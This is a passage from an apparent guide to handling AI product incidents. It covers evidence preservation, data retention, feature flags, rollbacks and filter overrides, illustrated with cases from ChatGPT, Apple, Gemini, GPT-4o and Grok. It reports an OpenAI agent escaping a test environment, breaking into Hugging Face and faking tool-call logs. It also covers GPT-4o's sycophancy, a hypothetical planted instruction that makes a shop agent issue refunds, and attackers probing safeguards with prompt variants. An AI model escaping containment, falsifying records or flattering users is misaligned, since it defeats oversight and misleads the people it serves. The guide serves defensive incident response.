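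The GDPR's *Article 32 Security of processing* lists the ability to restore access to personal data in a timely manner among the security measures companies should take where appropriate. The only way to know whether a backup will do this is to restore it. In a test, staff load the backup into a separate system, count the conversations, time the process and check that each conversation opens only for its owner. Restoring a backup also brings back anything users have deleted since it was made, so staff need a list of those deletions in order to repeat them.

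### The ChatGPT outage of March 2023

Read-only access is the wrong choice when the fault is in the storage. ChatGPT had such a fault on March 20, 2023, when some users saw the titles of other people's conversations.

OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains the bug. ChatGPT's servers kept user information in a cache and shared a pool of connections to it. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed on the connection, and the next request to use that connection could pick it up. This usually produced an error, but occasionally the leftover data was of the expected type and a user saw a stranger's information. At 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, OpenAI made a server change that caused a spike in cancelled requests.

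OpenAI took ChatGPT offline. Stopping only the model would not have ended the leak, because the model was working properly and the chat history would have stayed readable. The company later found that the bug might also have exposed payment-related details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window.

ChatGPT came back about four and a half hours after the first public notice, but without conversation history, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Web Interface Incident* (2023). Nearly two hours later, OpenAI announced that it had found the cause of "the loss of conversation history". It closed the incident after ten hours, while still working on the history, and eventually recovered all but a few hours of it. The word "loss" suggests that the history was missing rather than withheld as a precaution. Withholding it would have been reasonable, since people could start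 new chats while engineers checked that old ones went to the right accounts.

OpenAI also searched its logs and combined several data sources to identify and notify the subscribers affected by the bug. It couldn't have done this if it had wiped its logs along with the faulty cache.

### Access, deletion and evidence

An operator that stops a product has duties to its users and to anyone who will later investigate the fault:

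| Duty | What the operator has to do | Where the duty comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Let users read their data and take it away | GDPR Articles 20 and 32(1)(c), contracts |
| Deletion | Erase data on request or on schedule | GDPR Article 17, the operator's own promises |
| Preservation | Keep records that could explain the incident | Court orders, litigation rules, the EU AI Act |

Letting users keep access to their chats conflicts with preserving evidence when they can edit or delete a chat that investigators need. Keeping a sealed copy solves this, because the user can go on using the original. But the copy contains the same personal data, so keeping it still conflicts with deleting that data.

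Article 17 of the GDPR, as published on activeMind.legal, includes exceptions to the right to erasure for legal obligations under EU or member state law and for establishing, exercising or defending legal claims. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* says the right does not apply where the processing is "necessary" for one of the listed purposes. Helping a company learn from its mistakes is not one of those purposes. An order from an American court isn't EU or member state law, so a company that keeps European chats because of one would probably have to rely on the exception for legal claims.

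Under Article 18, a person can in certain cases require a company to store their data but not use it, except with the person's consent or for a few purposes such as legal claims. This applies, for example, when the company no longer needs the data but the person needs it for a claim. A customer who lost money because of a chatbot's advice could use this right to stop the company from deleting the chat.

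### A deletion request during an open incident

Suppose a customer of the furniture shop copied some text from a website into the chat. The text contained a hidden instruction, and the shop's agent began paying refunds that nobody had requested. The shop has stopped the agent and is investigating. The customer, who also mentioned an illness in the chat, now asks the shop to delete the conversation. Under the GDPR, the shop could handle the request like this:

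1. Record the request and confirm that it came from the customer.
2. Check whether the chat is under a legal hold, an instruction not to delete certain records. The staff who handle deletions must be able to see the list of holds, or they will destroy evidence while doing their job correctly.
3. Decide whether an exception applies. If the shop expects to sue whoever planted the instruction, or to defend itself against a claim, the exception for legal claims probably covers the relevant messages. If it only wants to improve its filter, it should delete the chat.
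4. Copy what it needs to a sealed store. The planted text, the agent's actions and their times matter, but the illness almost certainly doesn't.
5. Delete the chat from the live store, the agent's memory and the cache, and ask the model's developer about any copy it holds.
6. Tell the customer what it has kept, why, and when it will review the decision.
7. Delete the sealed copy when the claim is over.

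The fourth step, removing irrelevant messages, is the hardest to get right. It protects the customer, but an opponent in court may argue that the removed messages mattered. Once a lawsuit has begun, the shop's lawyers may want to keep the whole chat and instead protect the customer by limiting who can open it.

### The hold on ChatGPT's logs

A much larger version of this dispute arose when The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI over copyright. In January 2025 the court refused to make OpenAI keep all ChatGPT output logs, but asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats users wanted deleted. OpenAI cited users' wishes and many privacy laws as obstacles. By May it still hadn't told the court whether it would preserve those chats. Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, then ordered it to "preserve and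 segregate" all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user or a privacy law required deletion.

OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, and lost. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyrights. His reasoning is also relevant to emergencies, because the people who caused an incident may be the quickest to delete their chats.

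The order suspended OpenAI's 30-day deletion promise for most consumers and many business customers. OpenAI moved the affected chats to a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open. The order didn't cover customers with a zero data retention agreement, because OpenAI had never stored their chats.

The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended, as of September 26, OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted data. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except most of the data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The parties also left in place the federal rule that lets courts penalise a party for losing electronic evidence.

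The Decoder reported that OpenAI estimated it would need about 12 weeks to prepare 20 million logs for the publishers and 36 weeks for 120 million, because staff had to retrieve them from an offline system and process them manually. OpenAI also warned that keeping deleted chats for longer created new risks of a data breach. A hold on everyone's chats therefore seems a poor model for an ordinary incident, where administrators can usually identify the accounts and hours involved. But the case shows that before a court asks for records, a company needs a way to exempt selected ones from deletion, because otherwise it must either keep everything or lose evidence.

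### Fable 5's retention rule

A provider can preserve evidence only if it has already stored the data. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it required 30 days of data retention on every platform that offered the model, even for business customers with zero data retention agreements.

The stated reason for the retention rule was safety monitoring. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Each looks harmless or unremarkable by itself, but together they show what the attacker is doing. In its statement on the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic conceded that the rule had "real costs for us with customers", but said it allowed the company to research and mitigate ways past the safeguards.

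By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them when, for example, an automated system flags potential harm. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't change. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

A 30-day retention period is short for an investigation. Fable 5 was available for only three days before the suspension, so scheduled deletion of records from those days would have begun around July 9, just over a week after the model returned. If the suspension had lasted until mid-July, the unflagged records would have expired while the model was off, unless someone had placed them on hold.

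Many customers in regulated industries found it difficult to use a model with data retention. At the start of September, Anthropic announced a new arrangement, which Axios covered in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) along with the release of Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a plan that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems still look for misuse and send warnings to the customer's staff. Until the arrangement is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 with zero retention. Retention for 30 days remains the default, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

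This protects confidential data better, but it also splits the evidence among customers. If someone attacks the model through several customers' accounts, investigators may need records from each customer, and each has its own deletion schedule. Anthropic may have no stored conversations for a customer on the interim arrangement, except any that Anthropic's systems flagged, which it may keep for up to two years. These customers should therefore keep their own logs.

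### Keeping the logs and handing them over

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A deployer could face a dispute like the one that followed, even though this incident came from a test and not a product failure. In a letter of August 3 (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026), fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve all potentially relevant material. They named eleven categories, including everything about the unreleased model involved, how OpenAI learned of the break-in, and earlier incidents. They warned that if anyone sued, failing to preserve this material could lead to spoliation sanctions (penalties for destroying evidence).

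The letter was not a court order, but American companies generally have to preserve evidence once they can foresee a lawsuit. After receiving the letter, OpenAI could hardly argue that it hadn't foreseen a lawsuit. The demand covers much more than chat logs. If the model itself is evidence, a company can stop running it but shouldn't delete it or overwrite its only copy.

US Representative Greg Casar (2026) complained instead that OpenAI hadn't released the logs he had requested on August 10. The company had referred him to its own accounts and to assessments by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups. Casar objected that the investigators had only six days of supervised access and could not see all the models' output. They could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, although agents had first crossed OpenAI's internet boundary on May 26.

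A company can preserve logs without publishing them, and logs of a break-in may contain stolen passwords or instructions for repeating the attack. In the blog proposal *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, Xiyue (2026) suggests sharing such details only with people who need them for their work, while giving an independent evaluator secure access to the evidence. Casar's objection to the narrow period seems stronger than his demand for public release, because outside investigators can't judge how a problem began if the company withholds records from the problem's first month.

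Casar also noted that some of the agents had faked records of their tool calls and tried to alter transcripts. An agent's own account of its work is therefore weak evidence. The gateway and the connected software should write separate logs to a store that the agent has no permission to change.

### Fixing the fault without destroying the evidence

A quick fix can destroy evidence even if it leaves the logs intact. Suppose a recruitment system starts rejecting applicants from one ethnic group, and an engineer saves last week's configuration over the current one. The rejections stop, but the settings that caused them are gone.

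The EU AI Act restricts how a provider (the company that develops a system or puts it on the market) may alter a high-risk system while investigating a serious incident. Many recruitment tools count as high-risk. Article 73(6), in the official text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, requires the provider to investigate without delay and take corrective action. The provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

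Read literally, this covers only investigations, and a provider could argue that an emergency repair isn't one. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is broader. It would require notice before any change that could harm the assessment, such as updating the software or configuration of the components involved, disabling monitoring tools or modifying log files. On that reading, a provider might have to inform the authorities before a rollback, a filter override or a memory reset, all of which are meant to work within minutes.

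The provider has to inform the authorities but doesn't have to wait for their permission, and Article 73(5) allows an incomplete first report. The provider can satisfy both duties by acting in the right order. It first stops the system at the gateway, which ends the harm without changing the model, its settings or its logs. It then takes an evidence snapshot and sends the authorities a short notice before making the repair. If the system is too important to stop, the provider can copy the settings, block deletion of the logs, send the notice and then apply the fix almost as quickly.

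The snapshot should include the exact versions of the model, prompts and filters, the retrieved documents, the tool permissions, and the full sequence of inputs and outputs. Staff should first copy whatever will disappear soonest, such as memory and caches, and record a digital fingerprint of each file so they can later show that nobody changed it. Xiyue recommends securing logs and versions within six hours, before the company settles on an explanation. The snapshot doesn't remove the duty to inform the authorities, but with it, a repair is much less likely to stop them from finding the cause.

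The rule has little practical effect yet. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* implies that Article 73 has formally applied since August 2, 2026. But the sections that define high-risk systems and set most of their requirements start later. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the high-risk rules will apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The law firm Pinsent Masons counts incident reporting among the delayed duties.

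A company that rents its model from a developer can't include the model in its snapshot, but it can record the exact version name and ask the developer in writing to keep that version available to investigators. It should do this promptly, because the developer may be about to replace that version as part of its own repair.

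## Disabling one feature or returning to an earlier version

An exact record of the model, prompts and filters that were running helps investigators, and it also lets engineers see which versions they can return to. Rollback, which restores an earlier version, and feature flags, which turn off a single function, are two controls that have a broader effect than a filter change but keep the product running. At the furniture shop, a flag would remove the assistant's refund tool, whereas a rollback would restore last week's assistant, including its refund tool.

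### How a flag takes effect

A flag is a named setting, such as "refund tool: on", in a central settings service. Each of the product's servers keeps a copy. When a customer sends a message, the server goes through three steps:

1. It looks up the flag in its copy.
2. It applies any rules attached to the flag, such as "on for 10% of customers" or "off in Germany", to this customer.
3. If the result is "on", it includes the refund tool among those it offers the model. If the result is "off", it leaves the tool out and rejects any call to it.

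To turn the tool off for everyone, an administrator changes the central setting. Either the settings service sends the change to the servers, or the servers check for changes, perhaps every 30 seconds.

Every flag also needs a default value for when a server has no saved copy of the flag's setting and can't reach the settings service, which can happen just after a restart. If the default is "on", a restarted server may re-enable the refund tool during the incident, so risky functions should default to "off".

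In an AI product, the feature flag that turns a function on or off should also control any mention of that function in the system prompt. If the prompt still describes a disabled refund tool, the model may offer customers refunds it can no longer issue.

Browsers and phones are slower to pick up a change. A web page often reads its flags only when it loads, so a tab that a customer opened in the morning may still show a "request refund" button in the afternoon. A phone app may read them at launch, and can't read them at all while the phone is offline. This does little harm if the function runs on the operator's servers, which can refuse the request whatever the screen shows. But some AI features run on the phone itself, where the server can't block them. The app can turn such a feature off only if its developers made it check a remote flag. Otherwise, they have to release new software and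 wait for people to install it.

### Apple's news summaries

Apple seems to have been in that position in January 2025. Its newest iPhones could summarize several notifications in a line or two. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI, understood that a small Apple model running on the phone produced these summaries. In December 2024, one summary, shown as an alert from the BBC's app, included the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing an American health insurance executive, had shot himself.

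The BBC complained that month. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, Apple didn't respond until January, when it promised an update to make clear that AI had written the summaries. Critics thought this far too little, and the feature went on to garble headlines from the Washington Post. Apple then turned off summaries for all news and entertainment apps.

The decision became public on January 16 with a test version of the iPhone's software. MacRumors' *Apple Releases iOS 18.3 With Visual Intelligence and Notification Summary Improvements* (2025) dates the general release to January 27. Ordinary users therefore got the change eleven days after the decision became public and more than six weeks after the Mangione alert. Anyone who put off installing the update presumably kept getting the summaries. If the phones had checked a remote flag once a day,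 most of them would have stopped showing the summaries within a day or two.

Apple turned off summaries by app category, which only roughly matched the fault. The Apple news site 9to5Mac presumed that entertainment apps were included because podcast and video apps often send notifications that look like headlines. Summaries stayed on for all other categories, but now appeared in italics to distinguish them from ordinary notifications.

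With the summary off, readers saw the headline that the news organisation had written. Few emergency controls have such a good fallback. Users lost little without the feature, so Apple had little reason to try a label first.

News summaries returned later in 2025 with iOS 26. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* describes a setup screen where users choose whether to receive them, with a red warning that a summary may change a headline's meaning. Apple said little about what else it had changed, so it's hard to judge whether the summaries had become more accurate or Apple had mainly left readers to check them.

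### Gemini's images of people

Gemini generates images on Google's servers, so Google could disable a feature without waiting for users to install an update. Google added an image generator to Gemini at the start of February 2024. Three weeks later, users were complaining that its pictures misrepresented the race of historical figures. Google paused the feature on February 22 (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

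The pause covered only images of people, and the rest of Gemini stayed available. The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google executive in charge, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that Google had made two errors. It had tuned the feature to show a range of people but failed to allow for prompts where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Google had done this tuning for one feature of the Gemini app, which is separate from Search and the underlying models, so it did not need to switch those off.

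Generating images of people is harder to turn off than a refund tool, which has its own code and name. A prompt for a busy street or a football match will probably produce people without mentioning them. To block them, the software has to judge each prompt or finished picture, so this kind of switch is partly a filter and makes the mistakes filters make. Turning off all image generation would have been simpler and more certain. A switch that misses some pictures is good enough if the pictures are embarrassing, but not if they are illegal to make.

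A flag can remove a function quickly, but it doesn't speed up the repair. On August 28, 2024, just over six months after the pause, Google announced that Gemini would again generate images of people. Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) confirms the date. By then Google had replaced the image model, Imagen 2, with Imagen 3. Google's *New in Gemini* describes a staged return, beginning with an early version for paying users in English. The flag rules that limit a new feature to some users can also bring an old one back in stages, so fewer people see the fault if it reappears.

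### What a rollback has to restore

Google couldn't have rolled the feature back, because it had no earlier version that drew people well. Where a good version does exist, the operator has to restore more than the model. As with a fallback, the prompts and filters have to suit the model, and so do the tool definitions, the texts that describe what each tool does and which details it needs. An older model can fail when the parts around it are newer:

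| Part left at its newer version | What can go wrong with the older model |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Instructions that restrain the newer model's habits make the older one curt or unhelpful |
| Tool definitions | The older model misreads a new tool, or leaves out a detail that the refund software now requires |
| Filters | A filter that expects a new answer format blocks harmless answers or misses harmful ones |
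| Conversation store | Long chats exceed the amount of text the older model can read at once |

The simplest protection is to treat these parts as one release. Each time the shop changes any of them, it saves a list of the exact versions that ran together and passed its tests. In an emergency, staff restore every version on the list, try them on a small share of customers, and then move everyone over. They also have to turn off automatic updates, which may otherwise reinstall the faulty version.

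Returning to an earlier version can't reverse everything. If the bank has changed what its payment software accepts since last week, an old tool definition will produce requests that the bank rejects. Orders and refunds from the past week have to stay as they are.

Developers that rent out models often offer a general name that always points to the newest version, as well as exact names for particular versions. If a deployer's software uses the general name, the model can change without any action by the deployer, which has no earlier version of its own to restore. Using an exact name avoids this problem until the developer retires that name.

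### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI had to return to an earlier version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. An update had made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

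The GPT-4o update reached users between Thursday, April 24, and Friday, April 25. OpenAI monitored it for two days, concluded by Sunday that something was wrong, and changed the system prompt late that night, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. On Tuesday all free users were back on the old version and paying users were to follow, according to a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. ChatGPT stayed available throughout.

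OpenAI sensibly changed the prompt first, which gave it time to roll back the model. Servers can start using a new prompt almost at once because it is a short text, whereas a large model has to be loaded onto many machines.

The prompt fix could also have misled OpenAI about the cause. Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, as saying that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had "found an antidote". This diagnosis was plausible, because the original prompt had told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference. But OpenAI's fuller account, published on May 2, attributed the problem mainly to training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. If OpenAI had stopped at the prompt fix,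 it would have left in service a model that was still inclined to flatter.

OpenAI also couldn't remove just the faulty part. It tests many small changes to training separately, then combines them in one model. A programmer can delete a faulty line from ordinary software, but removing one reward from a finished model requires retraining it. The rollback therefore also undid work on memory and fresher data, which may have been good.

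Before release, OpenAI's automated tests looked fine and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models had an entire section against sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the good results and released the update, which it later said was the wrong decision.

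The same blind spot affects emergency controls. An automatic circuit breaker that monitored user ratings would probably not have tripped, because users tend to rate flattery well. A slower rollout would have helped only if someone had been looking for flattery. OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over behaviour problems that it can't measure exactly. It would make sense to apply this rule to rollbacks too, and let experienced staff start one based on a bad impression and a few dozen transcripts.

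### Grok's image editing

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, had an easier diagnosis in January 2026, because the harm plainly came from one function. Its restrictions still left much of the harm in place. Grok has a public account on the social network X, where it answers users' posts. People can also use it privately within X, in a separate app and on a website.

On December 29, 2025, X introduced a feature for altering real photos, according to The Independent. Two days later Elon Musk, who controlled both X and Grok's developer, xAI, shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users then flooded Grok's X account with requests to undress women and children in photos, and Grok posted the results publicly.

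Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women, or about 200,000 for each day that xAI delayed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research and campaign group, checked a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated that the total included about 23,000 sexualised images of children.

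On January 8 or 9 (accounts differ), xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, and the number of images fell sharply. But *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Ashley St. Clair, one of the women targeted, who said that many of the accounts harassing her were already verified, which is a benefit of paying. The restriction also did not cover every way to generate images. The separate app still made them for free, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), and TechSpot mentions that people could also use X's desktop site or long-press a picture in X's app.

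Over that weekend Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok altogether. When an operator disables too little of a system, someone with less precise controls may block more of it.

xAI announced a second set of restrictions on January 14. According to Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, the public account would no longer edit photos to put real people in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. Within X, Grok would also stop generating such images in places where they are illegal. Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the separate app and website still made sexual images in private.

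The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes how nine Reuters reporters tested the private chatbot with clothed photos of themselves and each other. In mid-January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, often after a reporter had warned it that the person was vulnerable. In a second round at the end of the month, it did so for 29 of 43. The reporters wrote these prompts to probe for failures, so the rates don't measure how often ordinary users succeeded. But ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every identical or nearly identical request, which suggests that a much tighter limit was feasible. Euronews (2026) reports that the non-profit AI Forensics also found Grok could still make sexualised images after the January 14 measures.

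xAI had restricted who could use the function, what they could ask for and where they lived, mostly at the entrance that the public could see. A flag on photo editing in the image service behind all the entrances would have stopped every route at once. It would also have stopped harmless edits, such as removing a stranger from a holiday picture. That seems a small price, since the editing feature on X was less than two weeks old and hardly anyone could have come to depend on it.

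The half-measures may have been more a choice than a technical failure. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, argues that safeguards were left out of Grok for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She also found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, which comes in three variants. Whatever the motive, an operator needs a list of every route to a function before it can close them all.

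Disabling the function would have stopped new pictures, but someone would still have had to find and take down those already online. Victims told Nolan that X did not answer their reports or remove the images. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described a new investigation that found such material still on Grok's platform. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an inquiry on January 12, and its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the inquiry as still open in October.

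### When a narrow control is enough

A narrow control works if the harm stays within one function and users have no other way to reach it. If the harm is everywhere, the operator needs a good earlier version. The four cases differ on all three points:

| Case | Was the harm confined to one function? | Could users reach it another way? | Was there a good earlier version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Yes, images of people | Apparently not with the same tuning | No, the feature was three weeks old |
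| Apple | Mostly, though the same model summarised other apps | Yes, on phones without the update | Yes, the original headlines |
| GPT-4o | No, it affected conversations of every kind | Not relevant | Yes, the previous model |
| Grok | Yes, image generation and editing | Yes, through the app and website | Yes, X without the new editing feature |

Apple stopped its model from summarizing headlines but left it running on text messages, which it could presumably misread just as easily. This is defensible because the same fault does less harm there. A false headline under the BBC's name misleads many people at once, while the recipient of a badly summarized message can open the original. But the operator has to be willing to accept the remaining errors, which italicizing the summaries won't prevent.

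Disabling a very new feature has nearly the same effect as rolling back, since the last good version is the product without it. The two differ more once a feature has been in use for a while. Suppose the furniture shop's assistant has handled refunds well for a year and begins to overpay after an update on Monday. Turning off the refund tool is the faster and surer way to stop the overpayments. Restoring Sunday's release would keep refunds available, but would fix the problem only if the update caused it. If the cause is an instruction that a customer planted in the conversation store, Sunday's release will read it too. The shop should turn off the tool first, then try the older release on a few test orders before giving customers access again.

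If the harm occurs throughout the product and no earlier version was any better, neither disabling a feature nor returning to an earlier version will help, and the operator's only remaining option is to shut the product down.

### Old faults and lost fixes

Returning to an earlier version also restores its faults. Suppose Monday's update at the shop also closed a loophole that let customers see other people's orders. Going back to Sunday's release would end the overpayments but reopen the loophole, which some customers may already know how to use. The longer an operator waits before rolling back, the more fixes the rollback is likely to undo.

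GPT-4o was a mild case of this. OpenAI described the restored version only as "more balanced", and its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o well before the April update. The restored model probably still flattered users, but less than the updated one.

Operators can reduce the problem by keeping the previous release ready for use. When they find a fault in the current version, they write a test for it and run that test on the previous release too. Where possible, they put urgent fixes outside the model, in a filter or a tool's permissions. The shop could close its loophole by having the order system check who is asking, and that check would still work after any change of model. Operators can also keep the older model running on a little ordinary traffic, as with a second supplier's model. This ties up expensive hardware if the model is very large, but a shop that rents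 its model needs little more than an afternoon of testing after each update.

OpenAI had a good idea of how the earlier GPT-4o misbehaved because people had already used it at enormous scale. That seems a better reason for going back to it than any test result, since testing won't reveal faults that nobody has thought to look for, and the April update had passed OpenAI's tests. During an emergency, operators can warn users about a known fault or block it with a filter, while the new version may have faults they haven't found yet.

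## Overriding one faulty filter

A filter can limit the damage from a known model fault within minutes, but filters can be faulty too. Suppose the furniture shop's assistant starts telling one customer in five that it can't discuss their question, although the model is working normally. Rolling back the model wouldn't help, and closing the chat would turn away the other four customers as well. The shop needs to change the one filter responsible and leave the rest running.

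### How filters work and how they fail

A word list is the simplest kind of filter. It blocks any message that contains a listed word. Many lists also match letters inside longer words, so a list that includes a vulgar word may reject a question about a peacock chair. A list will also miss a word if the writer swaps one letter for a digit.

A rule joins a condition to an action. The shop might have a rule that sends any refund above $500 to an employee for approval. If the order system switches from dollars to cents, the same rule will hold up every refund above $5.

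A classifier scores each text for how likely it is to be harmful, such as 0.83, and blocks anything above a threshold. It can catch a threat phrased in words that aren't on any blocklist. Its mistakes are harder to trace, though, because engineers can't point to a list entry that caused them. Retraining also shifts the scores, so a threshold that suited the old version may block far too much with the new one.

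All three can block too much, block too little, or crash. Overblocking is usually the easiest to notice, because customers complain and the share of blocked messages jumps. Underblocking can go unnoticed for weeks, because the filter keeps no record of harm it didn't detect. A filter that crashes either lets every message through (fails open) or blocks every message (fails closed).

### ChatGPT and the name "David Mayer"

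At the start of December 2024, ChatGPT couldn't write the name David Mayer. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024), it stopped partway through its answer, erased the text and showed "I'm unable to produce a response." 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that the same thing happened when a user asked it to read "reyam divad" from right to left. That prompt contained the name only in reverse, so the filter was probably checking the model's output.

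Willison (2024) noted that the fault affected only OpenAI's consumer apps. Companies that called the same models from their own software had no trouble with the name. The block was therefore outside the model, so rolling the model back would not have removed it.

OpenAI said one of its tools had mistakenly flagged the name for privacy protection, according to The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024). By December 3, ChatGPT could write it again. But The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* lists other names that still triggered the error, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. ChatGPT had made false accusations against both men, so OpenAI may have blocked their names on purpose. The override seems to have been very narrow, unblocking one name and leaving the others blocked.

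The other blocks caused problems too. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor whose name was also on the list, said he had never asked for the block. A filter that matches names also can't distinguish between people who share one. The New York Times describes a theatre professor called David Mayer who had payments frozen and travel disrupted in his last years because a Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had used his name as an alias. OpenAI wouldn't say whether his case was related to the fault in ChatGPT.

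ChatGPT presented the block as a technical error, and users came up with theories to explain it, many of them about a member of the Rothschild banking family. A message that a privacy filter had stopped the answer would have been less mysterious and would have helped OpenAI's support staff locate the problem.

### Five ways to override a filter

An administrator can delete one entry from a word list, but a classifier has no entries to delete. For most filters there are five options, which run from the mildest to the strongest:

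| Override | What the administrator does | What the filter still blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt named users | Puts chosen accounts on an allowlist | Everything it blocked before, for everyone else |
| Change the threshold | Requires a higher score before the filter blocks | The clearest cases |
| Log without blocking | Lets everything through but records what the filter would have blocked | Nothing |
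| Revert | Restores the previous list, rules or classifier | Whatever the previous version blocked |
| Switch off | Stops running the filter | Nothing, and it keeps no record |

This order reflects how much of the current filter the administrator gives up. It doesn't match the order of risk to users, because they are usually safer with the previous version of a filter than with one that only keeps a log.

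Exempting users works when the people wrongly blocked are few and the operator knows who they are. Anthropic has permanent exemptions of this kind. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, vetted security and life science professionals can apply for access to models with looser filters in their field. Vetting takes time, so an operator has to do it before an emergency. An exemption also applies to anyone who steals the account.

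Raising the threshold helps if the classifier still ranks messages correctly but blocks too far down the ranking. If a bad update has given high scores to harmless messages, a higher threshold will unblock few of them and let through more of the harmful ones.

Setting a faulty filter to log messages without blocking them exposes users as much as switching it off, but it gives engineers a list of the messages the filter would have blocked. They can use this list to find the fault and check the repaired version.

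### What standards and products provide

NIST's *SP 800-53 Revision 5.1*, the US government's catalogue of security controls for computer systems, covers filter overrides in control AC-4(10). An organisation that adopts this control has to "provide the capability for privileged administrators to enable and disable" filters, and it specifies which filters and under what conditions. The furniture shop might let an administrator switch off the abuse filter if it blocks more than 5% of messages for ten minutes, but never the filter that protects payment details.

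A US defence requirement, in ATO Pathways' *The ALG that is part of a CDS must allow privileged administrators*, is meant to ensure that administrators have some means of switching filters on and off, so that they can respond to changes in security and in the organisation's mission. A separate NIST control, AC-6(10), stops ordinary users from disabling protections.

NIST intended this part of the catalogue mainly for equipment that passes data between networks with different security levels, so a chatbot operator can't copy all of it. For example, AC-4(8) lets an organisation block, strip, modify or quarantine data after a filter fails, but not pass it on unchanged. That makes sense for military secrets, but a furniture shop might prefer its chatbot to keep answering customers' questions while its abuse filter is broken.

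Google's Model Armor, a commercial product that screens prompts and answers for AI applications, offers most of the five overrides. Google Cloud's *Create and manage templates* explains the settings. (A "template" here is a saved set of filter settings, not a stored reply.) An administrator with the right role can:

- set a separate confidence level for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content
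- enable or disable the checks for malicious links and for attempts to manipulate the model
- choose "Inspect only", which detects problems without blocking them
- have the service ignore partial failures, which presumably lets a request continue if one of several filters breaks

These settings are easy to misuse in a hurry. The confidence level is the certainty required before a filter flags something, so "High" is the loosest active setting and "Low and above" is the strictest. An administrator who chooses "High" for more protection will get less. An update also applies to the whole filter configuration unless the administrator names the fields to change, so a command meant to loosen the harassment filter could alter the others too. Saving a copy of the old settings first takes a few seconds and makes it possible to revert.

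### When to switch off, and when to revert

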